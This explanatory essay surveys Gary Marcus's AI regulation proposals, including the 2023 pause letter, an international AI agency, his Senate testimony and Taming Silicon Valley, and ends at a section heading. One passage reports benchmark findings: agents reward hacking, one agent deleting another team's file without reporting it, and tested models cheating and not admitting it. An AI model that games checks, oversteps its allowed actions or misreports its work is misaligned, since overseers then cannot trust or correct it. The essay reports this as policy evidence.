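# Gary Marcus's AI policy program: the international agency proposal, Taming Silicon Valley and his positions on AI laws

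## Why a critic of large language models wants them regulated, and the 2023 pause letter

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur who has campaigned since 2023 for governments to regulate artificial intelligence. He is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He also founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and then launched Uber's AI research lab, as Joyner (2017) reported in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*. He became known in the field for criticizing reliance on deep learning alone. (Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on data.) His later policy work includes a proposal for an international agency, the book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), positions on state and federal bills and, in 2026, a call to boycott generative AI.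 In February 2023 he co-wrote an essay calling for a pause on the large-scale release of new AI systems. A month later he signed a far better-known open letter, although he did not much like it.

A large language model (LLM) is a system that a company trains on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs are the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and of most generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, often with access to the internet and other software. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at almost any task. Training is the stage in which a company builds a model, and deployment is the stage in which it releases the model to users. The 2023 letter proposed halting a different stage from the one Marcus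 wanted to halt.

### Unreliable systems with growing reach

Marcus's case starts with how an LLM produces text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness. This procedure does not check the result against the facts. Marcus (2026) wrote in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that the output is often "spectacularly correct" and at other times "bafflingly wrong", and that users cannot tell in advance which they will get. In his May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, he gave the example of a chatbot that accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, official transcript, 2024).

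A program that makes things up does little damage while only researchers use it, but in Marcus's view LLMs had gained a wider reach. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he argued in March 2023 that intelligence matters less than power, which in practice often means access, since a person of modest intelligence who held the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Marcus coined the term "MAI risk" for the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed, and pointed to Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate more or less any software. By the time of the Senate hearing he had another example in Auto-GPT, a program built around OpenAI's models that could write source code and access the internet directly.

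Marcus also argues that nobody, including their makers, can vouch for how these systems will behave. He told the senators that "we cannot remotely guarantee that they're safe". He repeated the point in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his later reply to a critical profile by the technology journalist, writing that no one can guarantee that a given system will be honest, harmless or helpful. On this argument, a company that cannot predict how its product will behave should not be free to release it to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Marcus had spent years calling LLMs overrated, so critics could fairly ask why anyone should restrain a technology that does not work very well. He answers that LLMs are dangerous because they do not work very well and people are widely adopting them anyway.

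Marcus contrasts LLMs with "classical, deterministic AI", and observes that no search engine or route planner has ever hacked a website on its own or broken out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment). But a deterministic system can still be unreliable. A programmer can switch off the random choice in an LLM and get nearly the same answer every time, right or wrong. Modern search and recommendation engines also use neural networks, but they mostly lack permission to act, so the comparison supports his point about access more than his point about probability.

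The unreliability of the models also does not account for all the dangers Marcus lists. In March 2023 he relied on a Europol report about phishing, fraud and terrorist propaganda, and in 2026 he named AI-generated pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. Several of these are cases of misuse, and a reliable model would help a criminal more than an erratic one. Unreliability explains the false accusation against the law professor, but making models more dependable would not remove the danger of AI-generated pathogens.

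In September 2026 Marcus summed up his position as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", without giving a number for either. P(doom) is the probability that someone assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, and p(dystopia) is the chance of catastrophes and social breakdown that people would survive. He argued that humans are too spread out, too genetically varied and too resilient to be wiped out, and that they would fight back but might take casualties. He held roughly the same view in 2023 but was less sure of it. Asked then whether AI would kill everyone, he wrote that he didn't know and neither did the reader. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) noted that he had signed the pause letter in March but declined to sign a shorter statement on extinction risk that circulated two months later.

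### The pause letter

Marcus raised the idea of pausing AI deployment before the 2023 pause letter. In February 2023 Microsoft released a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, which told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Later that month, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament and former cabinet minister, set out three ways a government could respond to such releases. It could leave companies to regulate themselves, or ban the research outright, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed. The third option was to let research continue under ethical rules but pause large-scale deployment, such as releasing open-ended chatbots to hundreds of millions of customers, until a safety framework existed.

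They chose the pause on deployment and modeled it on drug regulation. A drug company starts with a small trial and moves to larger ones only when regulators accept the evidence so far, and an AI company would widen its release in the same way. As their example of the harm loose oversight allows, they cited thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. They did not say who would run the trials for AI or how much evidence would be enough.

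The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter a month later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, enforced by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, and liability for harm that AI causes.

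More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. FLI's page shows a total of 31,810 signatures, but Marcus wrote that spring of more than 50,000. FLI admitted that pranksters had added false names to the early list, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference.

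In *I am not afraid of robots*, Marcus explained that he signed the pause letter because he wanted people to speak up in a coordinated way, though he saw no realistic chance of a moratorium. The text was finished and about 30 prominent people had signed it when he first saw it, so he could only join or stay out. He thought a coalition that included people he often disagreed with, such as Musk and Bengio, was worth some discomfort. He "held [his] nose" at the suggestion that AGI was close. He also conceded that nobody had a way to ensure compliance, that China might carry on, and that no one outside OpenAI knew how large GPT-4 was, which made a limit of "more powerful than GPT-4" difficult to enforce.

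Marcus would have preferred his February version because he argued that the danger lay in unreliable systems with wide access. In March 2023 those systems were Bing and ChatGPT, which were already on the market. FLI's pause would have left both in place and stopped only their successors. A halt to training makes most sense to someone who fears what the next model will be able to do, and Marcus mostly did not. He returned to deployment at the Senate hearing, where, Commonweal reported, he asked for a moratorium on it while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, resisted one on development.

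Critics objected to the letter for opposite reasons. Some thought it advertised the technology it was supposed to restrain. In PopSci's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres blamed longtermism, the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future. Torres argued that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, that billionaires had believed them, and that companies had then begun to build what the signatories now feared. The Distributed AI Research Institute, led by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded with its own letter, which focused on AI companies' current exploitative practices.

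In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus granted that the text was too "hypey" but rejected nearly all the other criticisms. He wrote that people should judge the letter by its content, not its sponsor, and that many who signed worried at least as much about near-term harm as about distant risks. He found it baffling that Gebru, after years of criticising LLMs, would pass up a chance to oppose bigger ones, and argued that deaths from car accidents are no reason to stop cancer research. This is fair, but it does not fully answer Torres, who complained that talk of godlike machines attracts money and builders. The letter Marcus signed contained a good deal of that talk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that AGI might well arrive sooner than many expected and that concern about it does not exclude concern about discrimination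 or misinformation.

The other group thought a pause unworkable or harmful. Reason (2023) objected that developing powerful AI only once people are confident of its effects would take nearly perfect foresight, which humans do not have. The magazine sided with OpenAI, whose stated policy was to learn by deploying less powerful versions first. Marcus's drug-trial model holds up better against this objection than FLI's wording does, because drug regulators require evidence at each scale before the next, rather than foresight. This is also learning by deployment, except that someone other than the seller decides when to go on.

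FLI's answers to the practical objections were of mixed quality. It proposed to measure a model's power by the total computation used to train it, which was a workable proxy, although OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4. On China, FLI answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It acknowledged that six months was also too short to build regulators and auditing bodies, but said the pause could help to create the political will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the request too weak and wrote in *Time* that "we need to shut it all down". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his blog post *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, remarked that many of the signatories probably agreed with each other about little else. Marcus would have called that breadth the achievement, but it also meant that the signatories had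 not agreed on what conditions would have to be met before training could resume.

No lab paused, and no government imposed the moratorium. The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher* found no sign of the industry slowing in the week after the letter was published. Marcus still thought the petition had worked at some level, because Congress had understood that it could not wait forever. The Senate hearing followed within two months. By September 2026 he had lost faith in Congress too and complained that nothing substantial had come to a vote.

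### The premises in 2026

When asked about jobs at the hearing, Marcus told the senators that the world was "not that close" to AGI, and that its effects on labour would be profound when it came, "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He offered the number in passing, so it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast. He was more definite that the systems of 2023 could not really plan and had limited reasoning abilities. Elsewhere he called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

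On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's LLM, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

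These results count heavily against Marcus's scientific pessimism. Mathematics is only one kind of task, so they do not settle when AGI will arrive, but an estimate of 50 years is much harder to defend than it was. LLMs, described as an off-ramp from the path to AGI, have advanced a long way, and "mediocre" no longer describes them. His case for regulation is less affected, because he built it to hold whether or not superintelligence was near. The Riemann proof even gives him some support. People trust it because deterministic software checked what an LLM had helped to produce, and most of the work that companies now give to agents, such as answering customers or tidying a server, has no such checker.

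Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, tests his claim about reliability more directly. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or does something off-limits. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

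All of these are frontier or near-frontier systems with LLMs at their core, and the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. This is some evidence against Marcus's claims that such systems are "never trustworthy" and that the industry has no real way to make them more reliable, since some developers have found a way, at least on this measure. But the benchmark covers cheating, not the honest mistakes and invented facts that Marcus originally complained about.

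His claim that nobody can guarantee good behaviour still holds. If the 0.8% rate carried over to ordinary use, it would mean 8,000 bad runs in every million, and leading developers' models have done worse in other tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The Next Web reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time when testers asked about it afterwards.

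Gray Swan's results are useful to a regulator because the models did not all fail equally. If an outside tester can use 25 scenarios to tell a model that scored 0.8% from one that scored 62.8%, then regulators have something to measure in a pre-deployment review, which a system must pass before wide release. That is a reason to prefer the staged releases that Marcus and Rempel Garner proposed in February 2023 to a halt on LLMs as a class.

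## The proposal for an international AI agency

Marcus also wanted international oversight of AI, and in the spring of 2023 he and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, proposed an agency to provide it. The proposal grew out of his earlier idea for an international laboratory, a different kind of institution.

### A laboratory before an agency

In 2017 Marcus wrote an article for The New York Times calling for an international AI project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He had worked in both university and company labs and thought neither would produce the next breakthrough. A machine that truly reads has to parse sentences, connect their content with other knowledge and infer what the writer left out, and he thought any one of those problems could occupy a university lab for a lifetime. Companies had the money, but they spent it on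 narrow problems such as placing advertisements. CERN shared its results with the world and had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, whereas OpenAI had about 50 staff.

Companies have since built machines that read very well, largely by scaling up the methods that Marcus doubted, and this has weakened his original case for the laboratory. He made a better case shortly before the British AI summit of November 2023, when he argued that AI safety also needs a shared laboratory because the problems may be too hard for any single lab and not profitable enough for the large companies. Companies had strong commercial reasons to teach machines to read, but they have less reason to pay for safety research whose benefits go mostly to other people.

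A laboratory like CERN has no authority to stop physicists elsewhere from running experiments. A regulator can demand documents, refuse permission and punish violations, but may do no research. Marcus often asked for both, which caused some confusion. When he told the Senate in May 2023 that the world might need "something like CERN" for AI safety, Senator Dick Durbin took CERN to be an international arbiter of nuclear research, and Marcus did not correct him.

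### The article in The Economist

Marcus and Reuel (2023) published their proposal, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, in The Economist on 18 April. Marcus made the same appeal that month in a TED talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*. They complained in the article that hardly anyone was aligning the rules that different governments were making. Governments had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in the previous year, and Italy had banned ChatGPT. American states were writing different laws, and Britain planned to split oversight among several existing agencies.

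Marcus and Reuel thought companies should dislike this patchwork too, since nobody wants to build a separate model for each jurisdiction. Marcus later told the senators that companies might have to train 190 models, with great harm to the climate. He exaggerated, because a developer can train one model and then adapt it to local law with filters, settings and some further training, which is far cheaper than starting again. Common rules still benefit companies, but mainly by saving legal work.

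As a remedy, Marcus and Reuel proposed a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI (IAAI). Governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and society at large would guide it. It would look for policies and technical tools, and they described three jobs it might do.

One concerned what they called "off-label" uses, a medical term for prescribing a drug for a condition that the regulator hasn't approved it to treat. An employer can paste a job candidate's whole file into ChatGPT and ask for a judgment, though its maker did not build it for hiring. Researchers had some measures for gender bias in older, more interpretable systems, but nobody could ensure that a black-box chatbot would avoid it. The IAAI would work out policy for such uses and develop tools for auditing them.

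The agency would begin its work on misinformation by measuring how much there is, how fast it is growing, and how much of it comes from AI. Existing technology was better at producing misinformation than at detecting it, and companies might see too little profit in developing better detectors, so Marcus and Reuel wanted independent funding for the work. They added that the agency could consider how governments might penalize the wide-scale spread of misinformation, a suggestion that critics singled out.

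The IAAI's remaining job would be to give quick advice on new developments, with experts on call to assess them as they appeared. The example was programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which had just let amateurs build unreliable AI systems that controlled other unreliable AI systems. This example has held up best, because AI agents are now ordinary commercial products. Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute do some of the testing that Marcus and Reuel had in mind, without an international agency behind them.

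An advisory institute with good researchers could do nearly all of this work. But the article's first precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspection rights. Its statute was approved unanimously by 81 countries. The article's other precedent was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which Marcus and Reuel presented as softer because member countries make their own laws and take advice from a global agency.

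The two bodies are more alike than that contrast suggests. IAEA inspectors work under agreements that each government has accepted, and the agency refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council because it cannot punish anyone itself. ICAO does more than advise. Under its founding convention, countries must recognize each other's aircraft certificates only if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Other governments can therefore close their airports to aircraft from a country that ignores the standards.

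Marcus and Reuel did not choose between these models. They did not say whether the IAAI could inspect a company, which countries would have to join, or what would happen to a developer that ignored its advice. The only funding they mentioned was support from governments, big business and society, which fits poorly with their description of the agency as "neutral". They admitted that finding the right design would take time.

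Senators pressed Marcus on these gaps a month later, but he added little. Durbin asked how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly, and Marcus replied that the question was "probably over my pay grade". Senator Chris Coons asked which international body should lead. Marcus thought that the UN, its agency UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, should be involved, but he did not feel qualified to name the right model. He came closest to an answer the following week in *A very very brief history of AI so far*, his slides for a talk to the International Monetary Fund. He wrote that a voluntary agency would be a good start but perhaps not enough in the long run.

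### The American agency

Marcus was much more specific about what a national agency should do. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he asked for a cabinet-level organization because existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could each deal with only part of the problem. When Senator John Kennedy demanded concrete rules, Marcus proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines, and a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. He also wanted public money for research into more trustworthy AI.

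Marcus (2023) set out the procedure on 13 June in *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company planning a large release would submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the product is safe enough to release. He had said at the hearing that the case should show why the benefits outweigh the harms. Outside experts would evaluate it and could ask for more data or further safeguards. A small release for research would need little more than registration. After release, auditors would check the system for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, with government backing to make companies comply. Marcus also wanted licences and watermarks for generative AI so that investigators could trace harm to its source and establish liability. He suggested using the FDA's organization chart as a starting point for the agency's structure, with a commissioner at the top and directors for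 different kinds of AI or different risks.

How much scrutiny a system gets under this plan depends on its number of users. Marcus told the senators that a company could deploy a product to a million or even 10 million people, but not to 100 million without external review. This threshold follows from his worry about reach, but it fits less well with Auto-GPT, an open-source program that he said frightened him. Because anyone could copy the program, a regulator would have no single launch to hold back, and a criminal could misuse it even if few other people used it.

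Sam Altman of OpenAI supported much of the plan. Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that Altman had told him before the hearing that he liked the idea of an international agency. Marcus was surprised and said Altman should tell the Senate. Altman did, and cited the IAEA as a precedent. He argued that the idea was more workable than it sounded because advanced models depend on a limited supply of specialized chips and the United States has power over the companies involved.

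Altman and Marcus disagreed about which models to regulate. Altman's agency would license models above a threshold of computing power or, preferably, of capability, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was not meant for models with the capabilities of the time, whereas Marcus wanted review for the chatbots already on sale. Marcus's rule would give little scrutiny to a dangerous model if it had few users. Altman's would not cover a mediocre chatbot, even one with 100 million users. By 2026 both kinds of case matter, and a regulator could sensibly use both tests.

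IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, disagreed with both men. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, publish the results of bias tests. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so", because existing regulators had authority in their own fields.

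Montgomery's approach suits hiring or lending, where the law already makes an employer or a bank responsible for discrimination whether or not it used AI, but it suits general-purpose chatbots less well. Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or material for election fraud, and its maker cannot know in advance which a user will request. Montgomery conceded to Coons that the existing regulators lacked resources and some of the legal powers they needed. She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency after all.

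Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, said that Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He thought regulation had produced five failures for every success, and cited both the FDA and the IAEA, the two bodies Marcus most wanted to imitate. Marcus himself warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise. Senator Josh Hawley thought capture was so likely that he preferred to let injured people sue the companies.

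### Objections to a world agency

Reason Foundation, which publishes Reason magazine, made a libertarian case against the IAAI in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*. It objected mainly to the agency's work on misinformation. It argued that even if the IAAI punished nobody, a government that wanted to silence someone could cite the agency's experts as a neutral authority on what was false. The foundation also asked who would represent "society at large" and who would choose those representatives. It considered nuclear and aviation agencies false precedents because they pursue measurable goals, whereas generative AI has countless users who could never all sign an agreement and whose purposes nobody can list.

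That last point is weak. Airline passengers have not signed the aviation convention either, and an AI agreement could bind governments, which would then regulate the few companies that build frontier models. The worry about speech is harder to answer. Marcus told the Senate that existing law had no way to deal with wholesale misinformation, as distinct from individual pieces of it, and gave the example of a foreign actor producing billions of false items. An agency could target automated production at that scale without judging what any one person writes. But somebody would still have to decide which items were false before counting them, and some governments would misuse the resulting list. The IAAI could have dropped this task and kept the other two.

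In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay for the Yale Journal of International Affairs, Ryan Nabil argued more generally that a broad agency without a specific mandate would fail because AI raises different problems in different fields. Autonomous weapons belong to arms control, facial recognition to human rights, and poor countries' access to AI to development policy. Each needs its own rules and institutions, so he wanted existing UN bodies to take up AI within their own fields. Nabil also thought the nuclear comparison was misleading. Reactors and fissile material are physical and much of the expertise is secret, while data, algorithms and AI knowledge spread easily. Governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI.

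Altman's remark about chips answers part of this, since frontier models depend on scarce physical equipment that inspectors could count. Hirono's point about general-purpose tools answers another part, because one model can be used in all of Nabil's fields, and three UN bodies might end up testing it separately. But Nabil was right about the IAAI's mandate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguished four possible bodies. One would build expert consensus on risks, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would spread access to advanced AI, and the fourth would do safety research. Marcus and Reuel wanted their agency to do at least the first two jobs and the research. These call for different staff and members. Nabil suggested, for example, that a research centre like CERN might work better as a project of like-minded,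 technologically advanced countries, whereas a body that sets world standards needs their rivals too.

It was unclear whether rival countries would join such an agency. Graham told Altman that no world organization would get this right without dealing with China. Nabil cited the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, adopted in 2023. It was not binding and mainly stressed the need to understand the weapons, yet India and Russia were among the five countries that voted against it, and China, Israel and Turkey were among those that abstained. Nabil argued that countries that could not agree on such a resolution were very unlikely to give foreign inspectors access to their best models.

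Four months after the Economist article, Reuel co-wrote a more developed proposal. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues 2023) proposed an organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A certified country would have to regulate its own developers to an agreed standard. Members could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. This borrows the method that makes aviation standards effective, and it provides the enforcement the IAAI lacked without a world police force. It works only if the members together control markets and chips that outsiders cannot do without, which in practice means the United States has to be a member.

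### The Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI

In the spring of 2023, Marcus was working to create the agency without waiting for governments. He wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he was gathering collaborators and appealing to philanthropists. He was also consulting UN officials about how to set up the agency, and told Fox News, in *AI expert taps UN officials*, that progress had been "really … spectacular". In July he announced the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI at a UN-backed summit in Geneva. He had developed the plan with Reuel and Karen Bakker of the University of British Columbia. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, was the first funding partner.

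In *Jumpstarting AI Governance*, Marcus proposed that the Center offer "governance-in-a-box", a package of tools, training, consulting and good practice for countries without the expertise to write their own AI rules. The package would include methods for auditing AI systems and for examining them before release. Countries would get it at minimal cost and adapt it to their needs. Marcus reasoned that if enough countries adopted the same procedures, large companies would have to take them seriously. The plan avoided two weaknesses of the IAAI because it needed no treaty and kept both governments and technology companies from controlling the design.

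The Center seems to have produced very little. It has no known toolkit, report or client government. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, by David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb, still listed it among projects in development in September 2024. Deb, a managing director at Omidyar Network, was well placed to know. He and Harris were by then asking philanthropists to pay for a new interim body that would share good practice and help governments coordinate their rules, which was much of what the Center had set out to do. An undated World Economic Forum profile, *Gary Marcus*, names Marcus as the Center's chief executive but does not show that the Center is active.

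### What exists in December 2026

For a few months in 2023, a world AI agency seemed possible. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called for AI equivalents of both CERN and the IAEA. In his IMF slides, Marcus had sketched a good future in which governments founded a global agency that same year. But in March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too varied and the politics too difficult. Many now expected several overlapping bodies instead. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed starting smaller, with an observatory as a necessary step towards more serious regulation.

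The UN has built something closer to that observatory than to the IAAI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess and report on the evidence about AI without prescribing policy. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to the newsletter Impact AI. Just before it opened, Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* compared it to the founding of ICAO in 1944. The comparison overstates the Dialogue's power, because ICAO sets standards that countries face some consequences for ignoring, while the Dialogue sets none. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a company or compel it to do anything.

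National AI institutes do more of the technical work. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024 to compare methods and run joint tests. China was not among the founders. The network has no authority over developers. Britain's institute, for example, has depended on companies to let it test their models before release. Marcus wanted outside scientists to have that kind of access, backed by a law that would keep a product off the market if they were not satisfied.

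The newest plan comes from Britain, whose prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries on 30 November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes China, Russia and the United States, the governments whose absence would matter most. The compact is still only a proposal, with no power to inspect or compel. Its independent checks could become something like the IAAI's missing inspections if the members agree on who carries them out and what happens to a company that refuses.

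## Taming Silicon Valley: its account of tech lobbying and its demands

By the time MIT Press published *Taming Silicon Valley* in September 2024, Marcus did not expect Congress to create an AI agency soon. He wrote the book for voters and consumers, hoping that public anger would move politicians where expert testimony had not. The book has three parts, on what generative AI gets wrong, how technology companies shape opinion and policy, and what citizens should demand. In the epilogue, he suggests actions readers can take themselves, including a boycott.

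In the introduction to *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus names four problems: generative AI is unreliable, its makers talk about responsibility more than they practise it, they exaggerate what it can do, and a few of them are gaining too much power. He says things got worse with the success of ChatGPT, and compares how Microsoft handled two chatbots to show it. In 2016 Microsoft switched off Tay as soon as it began repeating Nazi slogans. In 2023, after the Sydney episode, the company made minor changes and carried on. A few weeks later it laid off a team that worked on responsible AI.

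The examples of unreliability have dated quickly. Marcus describes asking Microsoft's Copilot for rhymes with "some" and getting a sentence ending in "hillside". ChatGPT told him that 1 kg of bricks and 2 kg of feathers weigh the same, an error that Publishers Weekly's review of *Taming Silicon Valley* quotes. Williams reported that LLMs have since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the charge that companies oversold the technology is now the weakest of the four. Two other complaints in this part do not depend on how capable the models are. Engineers could not fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, and an OpenAI contractor paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to screen disturbing material.

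Michael Rosen, an attorney and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, thought Marcus blamed the software for human mistakes. His Washington Free Beacon review, *AI in the Crosshairs*, discusses Google's Gemini, which had drawn America's founding fathers as black. Marcus concluded that nobody knows how to make reliable guardrails. Rosen replied that Google's programmers had simply chosen bad ones, and that the company then fixed them. He is right about that case, but the public had to find the fault after release, and Marcus wants outside reviewers to catch such faults beforehand.

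### How companies sway the public and lawmakers

Marcus describes how companies win over the public in a chapter that Fortune excerpted as *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024). He argues that executives promise too much and that few journalists hold them to their promises. In 2019, for example, Musk said that a fleet of Tesla robotaxis would arrive in 2020. Companies also play down harm. Microsoft's chief economist argued in 2023 that governments should wait for "at least a little bit of harm" before they regulate. Some investors attack their critics, as Marc Andreessen did in a manifesto that listed "enemies" and complained of Communists and Luddites.

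The best-documented case in the chapter is a video that Google released in December 2023 to promote Gemini. In it, a chatbot seemed to watch someone draw and to comment in real time. The journalist Parmy Olson and others worked out that Google had assembled the exchange from still images and dubbed it afterwards, which Google later conceded. Google's share price had briefly risen by 5%.

Marcus is less convincing when he accuses the companies of warning about human extinction to make their products look powerful and to draw attention away from misinformation and fraud. He notes that dozens of technology leaders signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk and that none of them appeared to slow down. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but a company can sincerely fear a technology and still race to build it because it fears its rivals more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were not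 running AI companies, also signed the statement. Marcus's explanation is also most plausible if the models are weak, and they have become much stronger.

Marcus argues that companies warn lawmakers that China will get ahead and present AI as a future source of wealth that no government would dare to threaten. They also give money. In a podcast that IVN (2024) described, Marcus said that members of Congress had mostly failed to act because they feared that taking a stand would hurt them in an election, especially with donors. Executives also leave out information, as when Sam Altman told Senator John Kennedy under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention that he owned stock in the start-up investor Y Combinator, which owned stock in OpenAI.

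Marcus's clearest example of a plea to lawmakers is OpenAI's late 2023 submission to Britain's House of Lords, in which the company said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Marcus calls the submission "a masterpiece of rhetoric" because the company never acknowledged that it could pay for licences. OpenAI may well have needed the material, but that did not mean authors should supply it for free.

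Other researchers describe industry influence in similar terms. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about this influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems governments take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. These are expert opinions, not measurements of how often companies get the policies they want.

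### The test of the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence that money controls AI policy less thoroughly than Marcus suggests. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that AI companies and their boosters spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet four Democrats won Senate seats after campaigning against giveaways to technology billionaires: Troy Jackson in Maine, Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas. In an October survey, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI.

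Four victories in a year of large Democratic gains do not prove that the money was wasted. Voters were also angry about the economy and corruption, and they were split on which party would control AI better. Schneier and Sanders want Democrats to campaign on AI, so they have some reason to read the result as a mandate. They also describe the Trump administration as firmly on the industry's side, which suggests that companies can influence a government without voters' support. Money probably has the most influence where few people are watching, such as in the drafting of a bill, and election results are poor evidence of that influence.

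The results give some support to Marcus's remedy. After the 2024 election, he told a Seattle audience that government does nothing about such problems "unless people get really, really upset", according to GeekWire. The winners now have reason to fear voters as well as donors, though they do not take their seats until January.

### The eleven demands

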